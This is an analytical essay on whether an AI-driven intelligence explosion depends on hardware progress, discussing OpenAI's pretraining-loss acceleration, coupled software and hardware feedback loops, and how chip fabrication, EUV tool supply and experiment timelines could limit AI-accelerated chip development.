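In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's models. The scores fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

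OpenAI credits this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, even though it looks like the start of a software explosion. OpenAI also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and that it could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

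gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts by a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. For two years OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that it had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations have to beat it.

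The older scores fit this reading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The line before 2026 is therefore unusually flat, which makes the later one look steeper. From GPT-3.5 to the model that scored 0.76, log-perplexity fell by about 0.06 a year on average, so the recent rate is two to three times the average for the whole period. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

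Loss also doesn't measure a large part of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve and notes that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Models improved greatly in that stage from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining curve was nearly flat.

Pretraining sped up before any AI had invented a transistor, which counts against the conclusion that an intelligence explosion must wait for a scientific breakthrough. But OpenAI achieved this speedup partly by using much more computing power, so the curve is only weak evidence for a software loop that could run without new hardware.

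### Two weak loops together

Estimates that treat each loop separately leave out how the loops strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models these interactions. It starts from the kind of growth equation that Jones introduced and connects several research sectors in a network, so that progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

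A simplified example with two sectors makes the threshold easier to see. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the performance of the hardware. If AI does all the research in both, the amount of research labour, L, depends on both:

L = S × H

Better chips run more AI researchers, and so does more efficient software. Write r_S for the returns to research in software and r_H for the returns in hardware. One doubling of L eventually supports r_S doublings of S and r_H doublings of H. Because L is the product of the two, it doubles r_S + r_H times. Progress accelerates if:

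r_S + r_H > 1

If r_S is 0.7 and r_H is 0.6, neither loop can sustain itself alone. With the hardware fixed, a doubling of research labour leads to only 0.7 of a further doubling, so the software loop fades. With the software fixed, the hardware loop fades even sooner. When both improve, each doubling of labour leads to 1.3 further doublings, and progress accelerates. An analyst who tested each loop separately would wrongly conclude that no explosion was possible.

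Hardware would matter in this example even if AI gave chip engineers no help. Suppose they keep doubling hardware performance every two years. Each improvement adds AI labour, which improves the software, which adds more labour. When r_S is 0.7, total labour eventually grows about 3.3 times as fast as hardware performance (1/(1 − 0.7)), doubling about every seven months. If chips stopped improving, this growth would gradually slow towards zero.

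Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in the other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. The date depends on the model, and Ord has shown that a real singularity would require generation times to shrink towards zero. The 5% figure is more relevant to the sequencing objection, because an AI that does 5% of the work in other research is much less capable than one that can find new physics by itself.

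Work that AI can't do could weaken this result. In the model, such work doesn't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest of the work.

### When hardware comes second

The sequencing objection is probably right about the order. AI running on human-designed chips is already speeding up AI research, but there is little evidence that it has helped much with chip research. If software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which Forethought considers about as likely as not, AI may surpass human physicists before any chip it designed is manufactured.

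Someone who only wants to know when machines will overtake people could then ignore the hardware loop. But the explosion wouldn't necessarily continue at the same speed. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion happens without any help from the hardware loop and slows down after about 3 orders of magnitude. Better chips, or more of them, later set off a second explosion.

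If better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, hardware matters from the beginning. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which even improvements in software and chip technology together are not enough. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates only as AI and robots take over making the chips as well. It eventually becomes extremely fast because there is so much room for improvement. Both an AI that could invent a new kind of transistor and the transistor itself would be very useful in that scenario.

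Which of these worlds we are in depends mostly on how far software can improve with a fixed number of chips. AI companies are in the best position to find out. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders have to infer r from counts of published authors.

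## How much would experiments and factories hold such an AI back?

Even if an AI designed a new transistor in an afternoon, engineers would still have to build one, learn to make billions of them at once and equip a factory to produce the chips. The sequencing objection can therefore be about time instead of ability. Someone could accept that an AI might find new physics early and still argue that the chips would come too late to drive an intelligence explosion.

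### From the laboratory to the shipped chip

Intel's high-k transistor, which stopped current leaking through the gate's insulation, gives a rough guide to the early stages. For the later stages, SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who told analysts in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts." An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States gave figures for tuning the process and making each wafer.

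| Stage | What has to happen | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Engineers get a transistor of the new kind to work | About 8 years for the high-k transistor |
| Process development | They find manufacturing steps that make billions of them reliably | 4 years for the high-k transistor |
| Tuning | They run trial wafers, trace the defects and adjust the steps | 1–2 years |
| Factory | Builders put up a new fab, or engineers convert an old one | 2–3 years for a new fab |
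| Ramp-up | The fab works up to full output | 1–2 years |
| Production | Each wafer goes through thousands of steps | Months |

The total time is shorter than the sum of these stages because firms overlap them. Chip designers could start work on chips for TSMC's A14 process in 2026, about two years before its planned production. But some stages depend closely on each other. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company starts each new process in Taiwan because production has to stay close to research and development.

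Intel needed four years to get from a working transistor to production, and the fin-shaped transistor took twelve. In the estimates with λ = 1, if the software loop accelerates at all, software progress reaches ten times its present pace within about three years. A new transistor that took four years to reach the market would arrive after that.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer also estimated how fast chip production would grow if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed. The industry expects its capacity to make advanced chips (7 nanometres and below) to grow by 14% a year. With the AI, the engineer thinks output would grow by about 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, even if capable humanoid robots were available. After three years at those rates, the world would be making 8–11% more advanced chips than it otherwise would.

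The engineer expects AI to enormously speed up planning, fault analysis and technician training, but thinks equipment supply and slow physical processes limit production. ASML can build only so many EUV machines. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out what goes wrong. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment appear only after weeks or months of use. Robots would add little, because the most advanced fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repairs.

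The engineer is 70–80% confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks but much less confident in the assumptions about AI, and calls the growth figure a guess.

ASML's plans suggest that the supply of machines is more flexible than the engineer assumes. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, the company sold 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, and four of the newer High-NA type, which prints finer details. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard machines at around 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% in 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110, two and a half times its 2025 sales. Ordinary demand is driving this expansion, without any AI that can do all office work.

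On the other hand, ASML's customers already have plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry. Jacob, in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, reports that they ask for more machines every day, and that ASML still doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML has also missed its 2022 target, which Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports was a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026.

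Whether AI could help depends on why ASML can't build machines faster. The engineer blames specialised suppliers as well as assembly and testing. But Sterling, in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, cites analysts who believed, after meeting ASML's finance chief, that the limit was assembly speed, not the supply chain.

If so, better planning could raise output without new buildings. The number of machines under construction equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each one takes. At 65 a year and four and a half months each, about 24 are under construction at once. If ASML cut the time to three and a half months, the same space would produce about 84 a year. ASML already uses AI to find the best order for its production steps, and it is trying to shorten assembly. If output passed 200 machines a year within two years, which is well above what ASML plans, the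 engineer would see that as a sign of having underestimated AI.

The estimate also covers only the number of chips, not their performance. Graphics processor performance doubles about every two years. If AI sped up that progress by the same 20–30%, chips would perform 23–37% better after three years than they otherwise would. A modest speed-up in chip technology therefore has a larger effect than an equal speed-up in production growth.

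### Thinkism

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a more general version of the engineer's argument. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045 and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that an AI that had read every paper on ageing still wouldn't know how cells age, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone would have to run the experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to give results. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

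Kelly agrees that such an AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he argues against people who expect it to solve everything within days. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version on The Technium, lists data, experience and creativity among the things besides intelligence that solve problems, though creativity is an odd choice because an AI might have it.

The claim about physicists is too strong, because old data can support new theories. Astronomers measured the drift in Mercury's orbit decades before general relativity explained it. The scenario Kelly mocks also begins with an AI working out how proteins fold, and AI has since largely managed that. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has helped predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories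 had spent decades measuring, so Kelly was right about the need for data.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, and all of them apply to chips:

- **The speed of the outside world.** A wafer spends months in a fab, and engineers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
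- **Missing data.** Engineers can't trace a defect that their instruments don't detect.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and thousands of manufacturing steps can affect one another.
- **Human constraints.** A chipmaker needs permits to build a fab and to use dangerous chemicals.
- **Physical laws.** Only so many transistors fit into a square centimetre before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

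Amodei thinks AI would run into these limits at first and find ways round many of them later, for example by inventing faster kinds of experiment. He believes that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. One reason is that such discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

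Chips fit this pattern only partly. Hu and two colleagues settled on the fin-shaped transistor in a meeting of about five minutes, and more people like them might well produce more such ideas. But the long development of EUV lithography depended mainly on money and engineering. Amodei's tenfold estimate seems plausible for ideas about transistors, but much less so for getting them into production.

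### Fewer experiments, or more at once

One way to save time is to choose experiments better. Suppose that tuning a process takes eight rounds of trial wafers, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 32 months. An AI that analysed the results instantly would reduce this to 24 months. If it also chose the experiments so well that four rounds were enough, the job would take 12 months, with most of the saving coming from the fewer rounds.

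An AI that suggested depositing high-k materials one layer of atoms at a time might have saved Intel's engineers most of the two years they spent on versions that worked badly. The optimisation programs in Lam Research's etching game halved the cost of finding the right settings when an engineer did the early work. But nobody can choose the ideal experiment for a problem that hasn't appeared yet, and the Samsung engineer says new kinds of defect keep turning up as production grows.

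Running experiments in parallel can also save time, but it can take more wafers. Suppose engineers want to know the highest temperature a layer can survive, to within 1% of the range they start with. Testing nine wafers at evenly spaced temperatures narrows the range tenfold, so two rounds are enough. That takes 18 wafers and, at three months a round, six months. With 99 wafers, they could get the answer in a single three-month round.

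The number of wafers needed rises steeply when settings affect one another. Trying 99 values of each of two settings in every combination takes almost 10,000 wafers, and three settings take almost a million. The newest and most advanced fabs can start more than 200,000 wafers a month, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). At 200,000 a month, the test with three settings would occupy a whole fab for almost five months. A good experimenter would skip most of the combinations, so parallel experiments help most when they are well chosen.

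### Simulation in place of trial wafers

If a computer could predict how many chips on a wafer would work, engineers could skip most of the trial runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse list materials science among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments. The Samsung engineer doubts this would work for a whole chip process. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab is making a thousand wafers a day. Kelly adds that someone has to check any simulation against the real thing, which takes time.

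Past experience suggests that simulations are better for choosing experiments than for replacing them. Simulations suggested that a metal gate would fix Intel's slow high-k transistors, and experiments confirmed it. But physicists still had the wrong explanation of the light in EUV machines after the machines were in use. A simulation based on that explanation would have left out most of the light's sources.

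Engineers have also found ways to speed up some experiments directly. They can't wait ten years to find out whether a new transistor lasts ten years, so they run test chips hot, because many kinds of wear happen faster at high temperatures. The speed-up is roughly

speed-up = exp[(E/k_B)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins. E is the energy needed to start the damage, often about 0.7 electronvolts, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Raising the temperature from 55 °C to 125 °C makes the wear about 78 times as fast, so six weeks of testing can produce about as much wear as nine years of use. This is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind. Heating has limits as a test, because a hot enough chip starts to fail in ways it never would in normal use.

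### Designs that need no new factory tools

The easiest way to avoid the delays is to design better chips for existing fabs. Such a design doesn't need a new transistor, a new process or a new building. It still has to go through the fab, and if the designers find any mistake afterwards, they have to send a corrected version through again.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports what interviewees in a study of chip design expected from this route:

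| What AI achieves | Period | Gain in calculations per dollar | Pace of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| It designs chips 100 times as fast as people | 1 year | 1.5–4 times | 2–4 times as fast |
| It finds a perfect design for a graphics processor | 2 years | 10–100 times, or more | 4–14 times as fast |

The top figure looks too high. If calculations per dollar normally double about every two years, a hundredfold gain in that time is between six and seven doublings instead of one, which is less than seven times the usual pace. Forethought may have assumed slower progress without AI, though. The gain also happens only once, since nobody can improve on a perfect design.

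Even the lower figures, which are based on experts' guesses, seriously weaken the time-based version of the objection, because a twofold speed-up within a year would need no new physics or chip factories. Forethought adds that if software improved very quickly first, far more capable AI might then shorten chipmaking delays too.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate this would take a roughly 1,000-fold increase in research effort over the decade, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, or 10,000-fold if slow experiments and scarce equipment are also included. Even in their conservative scenario, which has no software explosion, they expect total research effort to grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers,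 a thousand times more than the higher requirement.

The extra factor of ten is an important assumption. Elsewhere, Forethought estimates that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. Suppose that progress depends on thinking to the power 0.6 and on experiments to the power 0.4. If experiments don't increase, thinking has to grow 100,000-fold to have the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in both. The extra factor should then be 100 instead of 10, which still leaves plenty to spare.

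But that formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If part of the work takes a fixed amount of time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up however much thinking is available. TSMC plans to start volume production on its A14 process just under three years after its N2 process. At ten times that pace, a new process would arrive about every three and a half months. A single wafer can take nearly that long to go through the fab, so engineers would have time for about one full test run per process. They can learn a lot from wafers that go through only some of the steps, but a tenfold speed-up still looks very unlikely unless wafers also move through the fab much faster.

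MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could make up for those slowed by bottlenecks like this one. That is reasonable for technology as a whole, but it doesn't help the hardware loop, which specifically needs better chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect firms to move people into running experiments, build more equipment and later automate laboratories with robots. Those measures would help with chips, but firms would first have to build the equipment and the robots.

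### Which delays have shortened

If people have already shortened a delay, AI could probably shorten it further. The record for chips is mixed:

| Delay | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fab in the United States | 665 days (1990–2000) | 918 days (2010–2020) |
| Building a fab in China | 747 days (2000–2010) | 675 days (2010–2020) |
| Building a fab in Taiwan | 610 days (1990–2000) | 642 days (2010–2020) |
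| Building TSMC's fabs in Arizona | About 3 years for the first | 1.5–2 years for later ones |
| Time between chip generations | 12–18 months before Moore's law slowed | About 3 years at TSMC |
| Printing speed of an EUV machine | 160 wafers an hour | 220 wafers an hour |

The national averages and the older interval between generations come from VerWey, who counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production, excluding the time needed for permits beforehand. He blames regulation for part of the slowdown in the United States. The Arizona figures come from 自由財經's *台積電在美廠發光！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, which says TSMC plans to send more of its own staff to supervise cleanrooms and other critical systems. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that the company moved mass production at the second fab forward from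 2028 because American customers urged it to hurry.

Printing has become faster because ASML keeps improving its machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that the company aims to reach at least 400 wafers an hour in the early 2030s. Chipmakers can install some of the improvements in machines they already own, so faster printing doesn't always require new ones.

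New versions of a known tool also reach production much sooner than the first version did. EUV took 33 years to get from its first images to products. ASML recorded sales of two machines for the newer version, High-NA EUV, in 2024. By July 2026, Intel was using the technology in high-volume production of some of its processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel had also qualified the same chip layers on the older machines, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the new ones.

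Construction may be the hardest of these delays to shorten by thinking. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large fab takes 30–40 million hours of work and holds about 2,000 machines, and that builders in Taiwan finished one very large fab in about 20 months. Building at that speed would take roughly 10,000 people working full time. Robots that could lay cable around the clock would be far more useful in construction than in a finished fab, where the Samsung engineer sees little use for them. Without such robots, even a very fast build takes about a year and a half. Japan's average construction time from 1990 to 2020 was 584 days, the lowest of any region.
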